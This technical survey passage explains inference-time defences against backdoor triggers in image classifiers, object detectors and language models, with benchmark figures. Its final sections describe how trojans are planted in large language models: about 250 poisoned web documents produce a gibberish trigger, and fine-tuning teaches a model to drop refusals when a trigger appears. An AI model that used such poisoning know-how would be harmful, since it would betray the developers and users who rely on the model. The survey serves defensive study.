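*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects of many kinds of change to an input, whereas blending and brightening each test only one. Its detector, TeCo, uses 15 standard kinds of image corruption, such as random noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, the defender records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and a high score indicates a trigger.

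With only four kinds of corruption, a clean stop sign might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, giving a standard deviation of 0.4. A triggered stop sign might keep the label "speed limit" under three kinds and lose it at level 1 under the fourth. The numbers are then 6, 6, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

TeCo needs up to 76 queries per input, but it uses only the predicted labels and requires no clean images. Without clean images, a defender has no obvious way to choose the threshold, and the AUROC does not reflect this difficulty because it covers all thresholds. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.998 for TeCo against a patch, 0.92 against WaNet and 0.68 against a blended image. TeCo's developers built adaptive attacks and concluded that existing types of trigger can hardly avoid the unevenness. They suspect that it comes from training a network on two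 goals at once, the ordinary task and the trojan.

STRIP flags inputs whose labels are unusually stable when the image is changed, while TeCo flags inputs whose labels are stable under some changes but not others. These tests can both work because the label of a triggered input depends almost entirely on the trigger. The target label remains if the trigger is intact, however badly the rest of the picture is damaged, and disappears if the trigger is destroyed, even by a change that a person would hardly notice. The label of a clean image depends on features all over the picture, which most corruptions degrade at a similar rate. STRIP uses one change that patch triggers usually survive, and TeCo measures the gap between the changes that a trigger survives and those that it doesn't.

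If this explanation is right, STRIP should miss a trigger that blending destroys, but TeCo should detect it. The results for WaNet fit this prediction, with an AUROC of 0.47 for STRIP and 0.92 for TeCo in the comparison by Hou and colleagues. Conversely, TeCo should miss a trigger that survives every corruption, because all 15 numbers would be 6, and STRIP should detect it easily. The evidence for this is mixed. Against PhysicalBA, a patch attack that prepares the network for changes in the patch's position and appearance, STRIP did better than TeCo on CIFAR-10 (0.88 versus 0.75) but worse on photographs from ImageNet (0.62 versus 0.93).

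### Following the input through the layers

A stop sign with a trigger sticker still resembles other stop signs in a network's early layers, but the last layer classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) detects triggered inputs by tracking this change across layers. In each layer, the defender sorts a set of clean, labelled images by how close their representations are to the input's, and records the rank of the first image whose label matches the network's final prediction. A real speed-limit sign might have ranks of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 across five layers, while the stop sign with the sticker might have 4, 30, 25, 6 and 1. The defender learns from the clean images which sequences of ranks are normal and rejects inputs with unusual ones.

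Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TED++* that ranks can mislead when the defender has few clean images. The representations have so many dimensions that most of the space is empty. A triggered input can lie far from all clean images and still have one with the target label as its nearest neighbour, which gives it the best rank, 1. Their detector therefore adds a distance limit for each layer, based on how far apart clean images of the same class lie. If the nearest clean image with the chosen label is beyond the limit, the defender replaces the rank with the worst possible one. With 50 clean images and a limit of 5, an input whose nearest match is at a distance of 8 gets a rank of 50 instead of 1.

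TED++ improves on TED most when clean images are scarce. Averaged over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, TED had an AUROC of 0.87 with 20 clean images per class and 0.69 with two, while TED++ had 0.99 and 0.95. Both methods need access to the model's weights. TED++ also needs at least two clean images of each class, although Le and colleagues describe a workaround for missing classes that reduces accuracy somewhat.

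The property would disappear if a triggered stop sign resembled speed-limit signs in every layer. Le and colleagues consider this infeasible so far. They tested two attacks, Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend, designed to give poisoned and clean images similar representations. On CIFAR-10, TED++ reached an AUROC of 0.996 against Ada-Patch and 0.931 against Ada-Blend. Both attacks are older than TED++, so these results show little about how it would perform against an attacker who knows the method.

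BaDExpert, a detector from 2023, tries to isolate the trojan from the rest of the network. The defender briefly retrains a copy of the network on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so that the copy loses the ordinary task but keeps the trojan. If the copy and the original network still give an incoming image the same label, the image probably contains a trigger. The method may fail when the trojan depends on the ordinary task, for example if it activates only after the network recognises a stop sign, because the retraining may then disable the trojan too.

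### How the detectors compare

The October 2025 comparison by Le and colleagues tests five of these detectors against the same nine attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and gave TED and TED++ five clean images per class. The table shows the AUROC. Its last four columns give the CIFAR-10 results for a patch, a warp, a trigger that works only on certain original classes (TaCT), and one with the same restriction that also varies from image to image (SSDT).

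| Detector | What the defender needs | Average, CIFAR-10 | Average, GTSRB | Patch | Warp | TaCT | SSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Confidence scores, clean images | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| IBD-PSC | Weights, clean images | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| TED | Weights, clean images of each class | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
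| TED++ | Weights, clean images of each class | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC are no better than guessing against SSDT. All three test whether the target label survives when the defender disturbs the input or the network. SSDT's trigger also depends on the input's original class, so the target label doesn't survive these disturbances. TED and TED++ rely only on the input moving from near one class's samples to near another's as it passes through the layers, and this happens whether or not the trigger works on other classes.

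TED++ has the highest average on both datasets, but its lead depends on the choice of attacks. Le and colleagues tested four attacks on TinyImageNet, and IBD-PSC beat TED++ on three of them. TED++ still had the better average, 0.89 against 0.82, because IBD-PSC scored only 0.34 on the fourth attack, SSDT. The comparison also leaves out TeCo, SentiNet and BaDExpert.

Results for the same detector vary so much between papers that only figures from the same table are comparable. For STRIP against the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99, Hou and colleagues 0.93, and Le and colleagues 0.64. Each group was comparing STRIP with its own detector, which had the best average in its table. A defender should therefore treat these rankings as provisional and calibrate any detector on the network it will protect.

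### False alarms when triggers are rare

Abbasi and colleagues name delay and false positives as the price of checking inputs at run time. As with searches of finished networks, false positives can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Suppose a sign-recognition service receives one million images a day, of which 100 carry a trigger, and uses a detector with a detection rate of 99% and an FRR of 1%. It raises 99 true alarms and

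0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

false ones. Only 99 of 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. In general, if p is the share of inputs with a trigger, d the detection rate and r the FRR, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × r).

For half of the alarms in this example to be true, the FRR would have to be about 0.01%, or one rejected image per 10,000 clean ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alarm a day.

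Measured rates are often far above that. Chou and colleagues found an FRR of 13.1% for SentiNet on road signs, which would mean about 131,000 false alarms a day. IBD-PSC's FRR on clean CIFAR-10 images outside the target class ranged from 0.6% to 10.1% depending on the attack, or roughly 6,000 to 101,000 false alarms a day. Even a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out many false alarms. *STRIP* reports an FRR and FAR of 0% in several tests with 2,000 clean images, but a detector with a true FRR of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of rejecting none of 2,000 clean images. That detector would reject about 1,500 clean images a day.

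A high AUROC doesn't rule this out either. Suppose 1% of clean images score as more suspicious than every triggered image, and the rest score as less suspicious than every triggered image. The AUROC is then 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one triggered image also rejects at least 9,999 clean ones.

The defender can reduce false alarms by requiring a second detector to flag the input too. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 98 true and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half would be real. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a badly lit sign may set off both detectors. Detectors that rely on different properties should share fewer mistakes.

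A car can also check several frames of the same sign. Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed adversarial patch next to it. SentiNet wrongly rejected 9.8% of the clean frames and missed 6.3% of those with the patch. With a majority vote over every ten frames, all the decisions were correct. The test covered only one object in one video, and a sign that looks unusual in one frame will often look unusual in the next nine.

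## Removing the trigger from an input before classification

A car whose detector rejects a suspicious stop sign still has to decide whether to brake. In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) point out that a system with little time often can't discard a suspicious input. The defender can instead alter the image so that any trigger stops working, then let the network classify it. This approach, called input purification, also makes false alarms less harmful, because the network will usually still recognise a clean sign that has been altered.

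Purification has to destroy the trigger but keep what the network needs to recognise the object. These aims conflict because the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Heavy blurring removes more triggers than light blurring, but it also removes more of the object. Replacing every image with solid grey would stop most triggers, so the defender has to measure more than the attack success rate (ASR). The other two measures are benign accuracy (BA) after purification and recovery accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label after purification.

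Most purifiers alter every input, so even a small loss of BA adds up. Let q be the share of inputs with a trigger, g the gain in accuracy on those inputs and c the loss on clean ones. Purification increases the number of correct answers only if

q × g > (1 − q) × c.

With a gain of 90 percentage points on triggered inputs and a loss of one on clean inputs, removal improves overall accuracy only if q, the share of inputs with a trigger, exceeds 1.1%. If triggers are rarer, removal causes more mistakes on clean signs than it prevents on triggered ones. It can still be worthwhile, because an attacker will pick the signs and moments at which a mistake does the most damage.

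### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

In 2017, Liu and colleagues placed an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier. The autoencoder's narrow middle layer prevents it from simply copying an image. They trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits, without labels, to minimize the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. It learned to rebuild handwritten digits well and other images badly. Some of the printed 4s that served as triggers came out so distorted that a person couldn't tell which digit they were.

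The autoencoder disabled 90.2% of the triggers but reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. In 96.8% of the cases with a trigger, the trojaned networks produced the same output as a network without a trojan.

The test was easy because the entire image of a printed 4 is unfamiliar to the autoencoder. A stop sign with a sticker is mostly an ordinary stop sign, and an autoencoder accurate enough to reconstruct the lettering may also reconstruct the sticker.

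### Cutting out the trigger and repainting the gap

Februus, the system that Doan and colleagues built, alters only the part of the image that most influenced the label:

1. The defender classifies the image and computes a heat map, much as in SentiNet.
2. The defender cuts out the hottest region and fills it with a neutral colour.
3. A separate network repaints the gap to match the rest of the picture.
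4. The original network classifies the repaired image.

The heat map comes from the network's last convolutional layer, which produces several coarse grids of feature values, aᵢ. Each grid gets a weight αᵢ, the average effect that its values have on the label's score. The heat at each position is

max(0, Σ αᵢ aᵢ).

If two grids have weights of 2 and −1, a position with the values 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. A position with the values 0 and 4 gets a sum of −4, which is set to zero.

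The defender decides once for each task how much of the image to cut. Doan and colleagues chose the largest region that kept the loss of accuracy on held-out images below two percentage points. Cutting without repainting lowers accuracy by up to 10%, so Doan and colleagues trained a network to repaint the missing region, using unlabelled images with grey gaps in random places. They also trained two other networks to distinguish repainted images from real ones, one using the whole image and the other only the repainted part.

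Doan and colleagues tested Februus on small photographs, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. The triggers were things that could plausibly appear in a scene, such as a flower, a Post-it note or a facial tattoo.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
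| Belgian signs (BTSR) | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

On both sets of traffic signs, the network did better on purified images that had carried a trigger than on purified clean ones. This is probably because the hottest region in a triggered image is the sticker, while in a clean image it is part of the sign.

Februus took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, well within the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues cite as acceptable for self-driving cars. However, its heat map requires the network's gradients, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

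Februus has to repaint more of the image when the trigger is larger. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack success rate (ASR) after purification was 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Februus was also less effective against a trojan that works only on certain people's faces, lowering its ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%.

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty meant to keep the trigger from showing up on the heat map. In tests on the Belgian signs, a weak penalty didn't help the attacker, while a strong one lowered both the ASR and the network's accuracy. The network's average confidence also dropped below 20%, which a defender would notice.

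Like SentiNet, Februus depends on the trigger being in one place, or at most a few. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) re-tested it on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*. Februus lowered the attack success rate to 12.63% for patch triggers, but the rate was still 92.67% for whole pictures blended into the image and 98.70% for the WaNet warp.

Do and colleagues also found much larger losses of accuracy on clean images. For trojaned networks trained on German signs, BA fell by 21 to 43 percentage points, compared with less than two in the test by Doan and colleagues. Do and colleagues explain that Februus removes regions that contain no trigger but matter for the correct label. But a defender who followed the original rule for choosing the cut would have stopped well before losing that much accuracy, so the two groups probably used different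 settings or had repainting networks of different quality.

### Filtering the whole image

Do and colleagues instead train a filter F that rebuilds every image in full, as an autoencoder does. Their filters also take account of the classifier. For a clean image x with the label y, variational input filtering (VIF) minimises

−log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁‖F(x) − x‖ + λ₂D(x).

The first term is small when the classifier still recognises the filtered image, and the second is small when the filtered image looks much like the original. The third term, D(x), measures how much the filter's internal summary of the image differs from random noise. Raising λ₂ makes the filter store less about each image, so details such as a trigger are more likely to be lost.

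Adversarial input filtering (AIF) drops the third term and trains the filter against a second network, which is trained to generate small masks and patterns that make the classifier choose a given label even after filtering. The filter is trained to turn the resulting images back into the clean originals. Both methods need labelled clean images and, in practice, the classifier's gradients for training. Do and colleagues trained the filters on 70% of each dataset's test images and evaluated them on the rest.

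Removing the third term from VIF without adding the trigger generator leaves a plain input filter. Comparing this filter with VIF shows the effect of altering the input more strongly. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of trigger, small patches and whole pictures blended into the image. Before filtering, the ASR was at least 99.96% and BA was about 95%. The last two columns show how many percentage points BA and recovery accuracy fell below the accuracy on clean images before filtering.

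| Trigger | Filter | ASR after | Loss of BA | Shortfall in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Plain | 2.30% | 4.15 | 7.79 |
| Patch | VIF | 2.52% | 7.70 | 11.27 |
| Patch | AIF | 2.37% | 5.60 | 9.03 |
| Whole image | Plain | 37.48% | 4.76 | 34.30 |
| Whole image | VIF | 10.52% | 7.53 | 16.50 |
| Whole image | AIF | 1.96% | 5.23 | 7.10 |

The stronger alteration lowered BA by another 3.6 points against the patch and brought no benefit, because the plain filter had already removed almost every trigger. It lowered BA by a further 2.8 points against the blended picture, but cut the ASR by nearly three quarters. A defender who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect has to accept the stronger filter's loss of accuracy in both cases. AIF did better than VIF on both triggers while losing less accuracy, so a filter's performance depends on what it removes as well as how much.

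The loss of BA also depends on the images. On German traffic signs, AIF lost at most 0.13 points of BA across five attacks, and the highest ASR with AIF was 7.47%. Signs have few shapes and colours, so a filter can probably discard a lot of detail and still leave them recognisable.

To avoid the loss of accuracy, Do and colleagues also propose "filtering-then-contrasting". The defender classifies both the original image and its filtered copy, uses the label if the two agree, and rejects the image if they differ. With AIF on CIFAR-10, this method missed between 0.9% and 5.9% of triggered images and rejected about 8% to 9% of clean ones.

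Comparing the labels of the original input and the filtered copy doesn't help a car that has to choose a label. If it used the filtered copy's label whenever the two differed, it would always end up with that label, so classifying the original would be unnecessary.

### Restoring the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, which lets it fill in plausible detail where an image has lost some. A defender can use one to repair an image after damaging it more heavily. Zero-shot image purification (ZIP) damages the image by, for example, blurring it or removing its colour, then restores it with a diffusion model. SampDetox adds noise instead. Both methods treat the classifier as a black box.

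In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods for fixing the strength of the damage in advance. If the damage is too weak, the trigger still works, and if it is too strong, it destroys edges and textures that the diffusion model can't restore correctly.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports very uneven results for ZIP. On CIFAR-10, ZIP lowered the ASR of a blended trigger from 100% to 3.62%, but it lowered the ASR of an attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels only from 99.01% to 88.20%. BA fell from about 91% to 82.54% for the blended trigger and from 92% to 80.13% for the other attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy were comparing ZIP with their own method, so they had little reason to look for the best settings for ZIP.

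REFINE eases the trade-off by remapping the output classes as well as transforming the input. If the transformation turns stop signs into images that the network labels "warning", the defender just translates "warning" back to "stop". The transformed image doesn't have to look like a stop sign, even to the network, so the transformation can change it far more than a blur could. However, the defender has to fit the transformation to the particular network, whereas a general diffusion model works with any network.

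### Testing one region at a time

Two methods from September 2026 need only the model's answers, with no clean images and no access to its weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, cuts out and repaints suspicious regions as Februus does, but finds them by trial and error:

1. A ready-made segmentation model divides the image into regions.
2. The defender sets aside any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
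3. The defender repaints each remaining region in turn and has the network classify the result.
4. If the label changes, the defender flags the region.
5. The defender repaints all flagged regions in the original image and classifies it one last time.

In one example, a network classifies a stop sign that has a sticker on it as "turn left". Repainting the sticker changes the label to "stop", but repainting the pole or any of the four letters doesn't change it.

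TRIM also stores a numerical description of every region it has tested. If a new region is similar enough to a stored one, the defender reuses the earlier result instead of repainting the region. After 1,000 images, 10% of the regions in CIFAR-10 images still needed repainting, compared with 28% for ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with ZIP and with ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size. The table shows averages over five attacks.

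| Defence | BA, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | BA, ImageNet-10 | ASR, ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89% | 97.94% | 81.58% | 78.45% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.34% | 8.82% | 62.99% | 38.39% |
| ZIP | 80.19% | 35.23% | 61.49% | 42.61% |
| TRIM | 85.83% | 3.77% | 76.81% | 5.06% |

TRIM has the best averages, but it lowers BA by about five or six points. The loss can be larger on road signs. For one patch trigger on German signs, TRIM lowered the ASR from 99.21% to 4.22% and BA from 96.98% to 87.78%. The ImageNet-10 averages include an attack with an ASR of only 10.46% before any defence, which is about what random guessing among ten classes would give.

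According to its title, the paper offers protection beyond small patches, but its main comparison uses 3×3-pixel triggers, even for the blended attack. Other tests include larger patches, triggers in several pieces and triggers that vary from image to image. The defender never repaints a region larger than a quarter of the image, so a watermark over the whole picture is a different problem. The results above don't show that TRIM could remove the blended pictures that defeated Februus.

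In TRIM's sensitivity test, repainting too much of the image lowered BA and weakened the defense. The trigger was a 24×24 patch, which covers less than 1% of an ImageNet-10 photograph. Before repainting, the network had a BA of 79.11% and an ASR of 90.7%. The most cautious setting, which repainted only the most suspicious regions, cut the ASR to 3.6% and left BA at 78.5%. At a looser setting, BA fell to 62.0% and the ASR rose to 9.3%. At the loosest, BA was 37.4% and the ASR was 12.4%.

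More repainting therefore made both measures worse, probably because the defender had begun to paint over the objects. When the object is covered, the network's prediction is effectively random, and with ten classes, it will match the target label about one time in ten.

The hardest trigger in the tests differs from image to image. TRIM lowered its attack success rate (ASR) from 98.12% to 16.34%. Stored verdicts help little against such a trigger because the same pattern rarely appears again.

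TRIM can also miss redundant triggers. If an attacker puts two stickers with the same target label on a stop sign, repainting either one leaves the other working, so the label doesn't change and the defender flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a related weakness, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one. In their test with two triggers, the ASR still fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. But in the two-trigger example they illustrate, the triggers had different target labels, so removing the stronger trigger would change the label and reveal that trigger.

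The computing time depends on how well the defender wants to repaint the image. With a diffusion model, TRIM took about seven seconds per ImageNet-10 photograph in most of the sensitivity tests. A simple algorithm that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels takes about 0.02 seconds per region, and a lighter segmentation model takes about 0.02 seconds per image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use the simple algorithm for small images and don't claim that the diffusion version works in real time.

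### Purifying images for object detectors

A self-driving car usually needs an object detector rather than a classifier. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A trigger can make it mislabel objects, overlook them or report objects that aren't there. Purification is harder for a detector because an image may contain many objects, and the defender has to preserve all of them.

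ODPure, the method by Zeng and colleagues, builds on the property that TeCo uses to detect triggers, their uneven response to different kinds of image corruption. The method works in three stages:

1. The defender makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, at three levels each.
2. A diffusion model restores every copy.
3. The detector examines all the copies, and the defender keeps only objects that turn up in roughly the same place in enough of them.

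In the last stage, the defender scores how far apart two boxes with the same label are by adding 1 minus their overlap to the scaled distance between their centres. Boxes that score within 0.5 of each other count as neighbours, so two boxes with an overlap of 0.8 and a scaled distance of 0.02 qualify, with a score of 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. A clustering algorithm then finds groups built around boxes with at least ten neighbours, and the defender reports the most confident box in each group. This procedure resembles the vote in randomized smoothing but has no provable guarantee.

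An object has to reappear in only ten of the 45 copies, far fewer than half, which helps when a trigger hides it. However, the same rule keeps a false box if it remains in enough copies. Because the defender groups boxes separately for each label, the output can contain both the true label and the attacker's label for the same object.

The next table shows results on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, for the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds and labels objects, out of 100%. The trigger was a chessboard pattern except in the last column, which gives the ASR after purification for a plain white square.

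| Attack and detector | mAP before | mAP after | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, white square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling, YOLO | 0.4% | 52.0% | 94.6% | 1.5% | 62.3% |
| Mislabelling, Faster R-CNN | 6.3% | 47.0% | 91.9% | 16.3% | 70.9% |
| Hiding objects, YOLO | 52.4% | 54.1% | 99.9% | 25.4% | 56.4% |
| Hiding objects, Faster R-CNN | 50.3% | 51.4% | 81.7% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| False objects, YOLO | 52.8% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
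| False objects, Faster R-CNN | 49.1% | 49.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 51.2% |

ODPure preserves the detector's accuracy much better than ZIP does. Against the mislabelling attack on YOLO, ZIP lowered the ASR to 2.8%, but mAP was only 30.6%, compared with 52.8% for a clean detector. Zeng and colleagues attribute slight gains in mAP in some tests to the diffusion model, which also repairs ordinary flaws such as compression artefacts.

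In their ablation, restoration contributed most. With YOLO and a trigger that hides objects, the full method lowered the ASR on COCO from 99.9% to 25.4%. Using only the most effective corruption, a moderate blur, left the ASR at 30.0%. Choosing one of the 45 restored copies at random left it at 38.4% and reduced mAP from 54.1% to 45.9%. Without the diffusion model that restores the images, the ASR was 94.5%, so corrupting the image and taking a vote did almost nothing on their own.

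The white square is the method's most serious weakness. Zeng and colleagues present it as an adaptive attack, but it is also one of the simplest triggers an attacker could choose. It has no fine texture for noise or blur to destroy, and the diffusion model may treat what remains as part of the scene. They state in the main text that ODPure still lowers the ASR by more than 60%, but in their detailed results, which also cover a second image collection, the reductions range from 22% to 56%. A sticker that looked like a real object, a Poké Ball, was easier to remove, with an ASR of 7% to 46% after purification.

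ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image, nearly all of it for the diffusion model. That is too slow for recognising stop signs from a moving car, which travels more than 200 metres in that time at 50 kilometres per hour. Zeng and colleagues recommend the current version for cleaning datasets, for safety audits and for checks in the cloud, and expect faster diffusion models to shorten the time.

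## Input-level defences for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by gradually adjusting pixels to make the target label more likely. That search doesn't work on tokens, because changing a token means replacing it with a different one. Testing every possible phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases. A defender can instead search among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, but the result may not match any token.

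Triggers also vary more in text than in images. Early attacks inserted a whole sentence or a rare word such as "cf". *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes later attacks that rewrite the input in a particular style or sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) also describes trojans triggered by a topic, and trojans that need several trigger words in different parts of the prompt.

A trojan in a text classifier makes it output one label chosen by the attacker, whereas a trojan in a model that writes text might make it answer any harmful request, slant its opinions or write exploitable code. A defender can test all 43 labels of a traffic-sign classifier, but cannot test every response a language model could write.

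### Early detectors for text classifiers

The first run-time detectors protected classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that don't fit their sentence. They use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A stray word raises it. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score is

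fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

The defender deletes every word that scores above a threshold and classifies the rest. In the sentence "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", ONION deleted both the trigger "tq", which scored 211.49, and "Jagger", which scored 85.85.

No threshold on ONION's scores completely separates triggers from ordinary words. In one review the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, while "soccer" in a clean review scored 86.90, so any threshold that deletes that "mb" also deletes "soccer". ONION removed at least one word from 28.8% of clean reviews, although this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

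In the same test, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered reviews. The ASR was 18% on those reviews and 100% on the other 222, or 38% overall. Most of that 18% probably reflects ordinary mistakes, because reviews that had lost only the trigger, which restored their original text, still got the target label 15% of the time.

RAP adds a word instead of deleting one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, start from the observation that a trojan overrides the rest of the text. With "cf" inserted, even a string of random words got the target label more than 99% of the time. Their method works as follows:

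1. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "positive", and a rare word.
2. The defender adjusts only that word's embedding until adding the word to clean positive reviews lowers the probability of "positive" by a moderate amount, for example by at least 0.1.
3. The defender sets a threshold from the drops measured on clean reviews.
4. When a new review gets the label "positive", the defender adds the word, classifies the review again and rejects it if the drop is below the threshold.

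For the clean review "The acting is superb", the probability of "positive" might fall from 0.95 to 0.75. For "The acting is cf dreadful", it might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the trigger "cf" still determines the label. With a threshold of 0.1, the defence would reject the second review because its probability falls by less than that.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts STRIP's entropy test to text and sound. For text, the defender makes copies of the input and replaces 70% of the words in each with distinctive words from other texts. A copy of "The bank charged me twice and buggy ignored my letters" might keep only "bank", "buggy" and "my". If "buggy" is the trigger, the classifier still assigns a high probability to the target label, whereas its output for a clean complaint with as many words replaced should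 have higher entropy. For sound, the defender mixes other recordings into the input.

At a false rejection rate (FRR) of 3%, the text version missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews, and 3.50% or 0.15% of triggered consumer complaints, depending on the network. These three results average 1.9%, but the paper's abstract reports 1.1% because it leaves out the weakest one. At an FRR of 1%, the method missed between 6% and 20% of triggered texts. The audio tests used networks that recognised spoken digits, with a burst of noise as the trigger. At an FRR of 3%, the method missed 3.55% of triggered recordings in one network and 5.45% in another.

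The text results depend on long triggers. Gao and colleagues put seven trigger words into each 100-word film review. When a defender replaces 70% of the words at random, at least one of the seven remains in more than 90% of the copies, but a single trigger word would remain in only 30%. Yang and colleagues tested all three detectors on attacks with one inserted word or sentence. The table shows the share of triggered texts that each detector missed at an FRR of about 1%.

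| Texts | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Rare word | 3.88% | 7.72% | 0.20% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Sentence | 27.78% | 99.23% | 1.35% |
| Offensive tweets | Rare word | 10.75% | 52.20% | 0.00% |
| Offensive tweets | Sentence | 29.85% | 93.58% | 0.03% |

ONION misses inserted sentences because their words fit together. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that it also missed most fluent triggers in models that produce text. In offensive tweets, ONION deletes swear words as well as triggers, so the classifier may label a tweet harmless even without the trigger.

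RAP did much better in these tests, which its developers ran. It needs only two classifications per text, while ONION needs a perplexity calculation for every word. But the defender must be able to edit the embeddings and know which label to protect. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the classifier to withstand added words in clean texts, which would remove the difference that RAP measures.

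### Planting a trojan in a large language model

Language models that generate text are much larger than text classifiers, and their developers train them on documents from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training documents, such as 0.1%. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

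They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter for every size, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

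The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

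The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trojan planted this way survives later safety training. In a separate test with a trigger that switches the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) also cites a conflicting finding that larger models need more poisoned examples. Even so, a company that trains on web text can't rely on a large dataset for protection.

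### Searching for the trigger, or for the output

Searches for trigger tokens often fail because a nearly correct guess may give no sign of being close. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) scored candidate triggers by how much they disrupted the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. The real trigger ranked first among 192 candidates in every suspect model. But a search that improved random tokens step by step never found it, because the score barely changed until a candidate shared part of the trigger. The method can therefore confirm a trigger only if a defender already suspects it.

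Clean training also links certain words to an output, just as it produces natural trojans in images. "Wonderful" makes a review look positive to any good classifier, so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes words with a strong natural link to the suspected target. It also notes that none of several earlier search methods had been shown to recover the attacker's actual trigger. *CSO-LLM* tested this recovery on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models, using the one-token trigger "mb" and the phrase "Tell me seriously". Its search did best by far, especially on the phrase. These tests measured recovery of known triggers, not the rate of false alarms on clean models.

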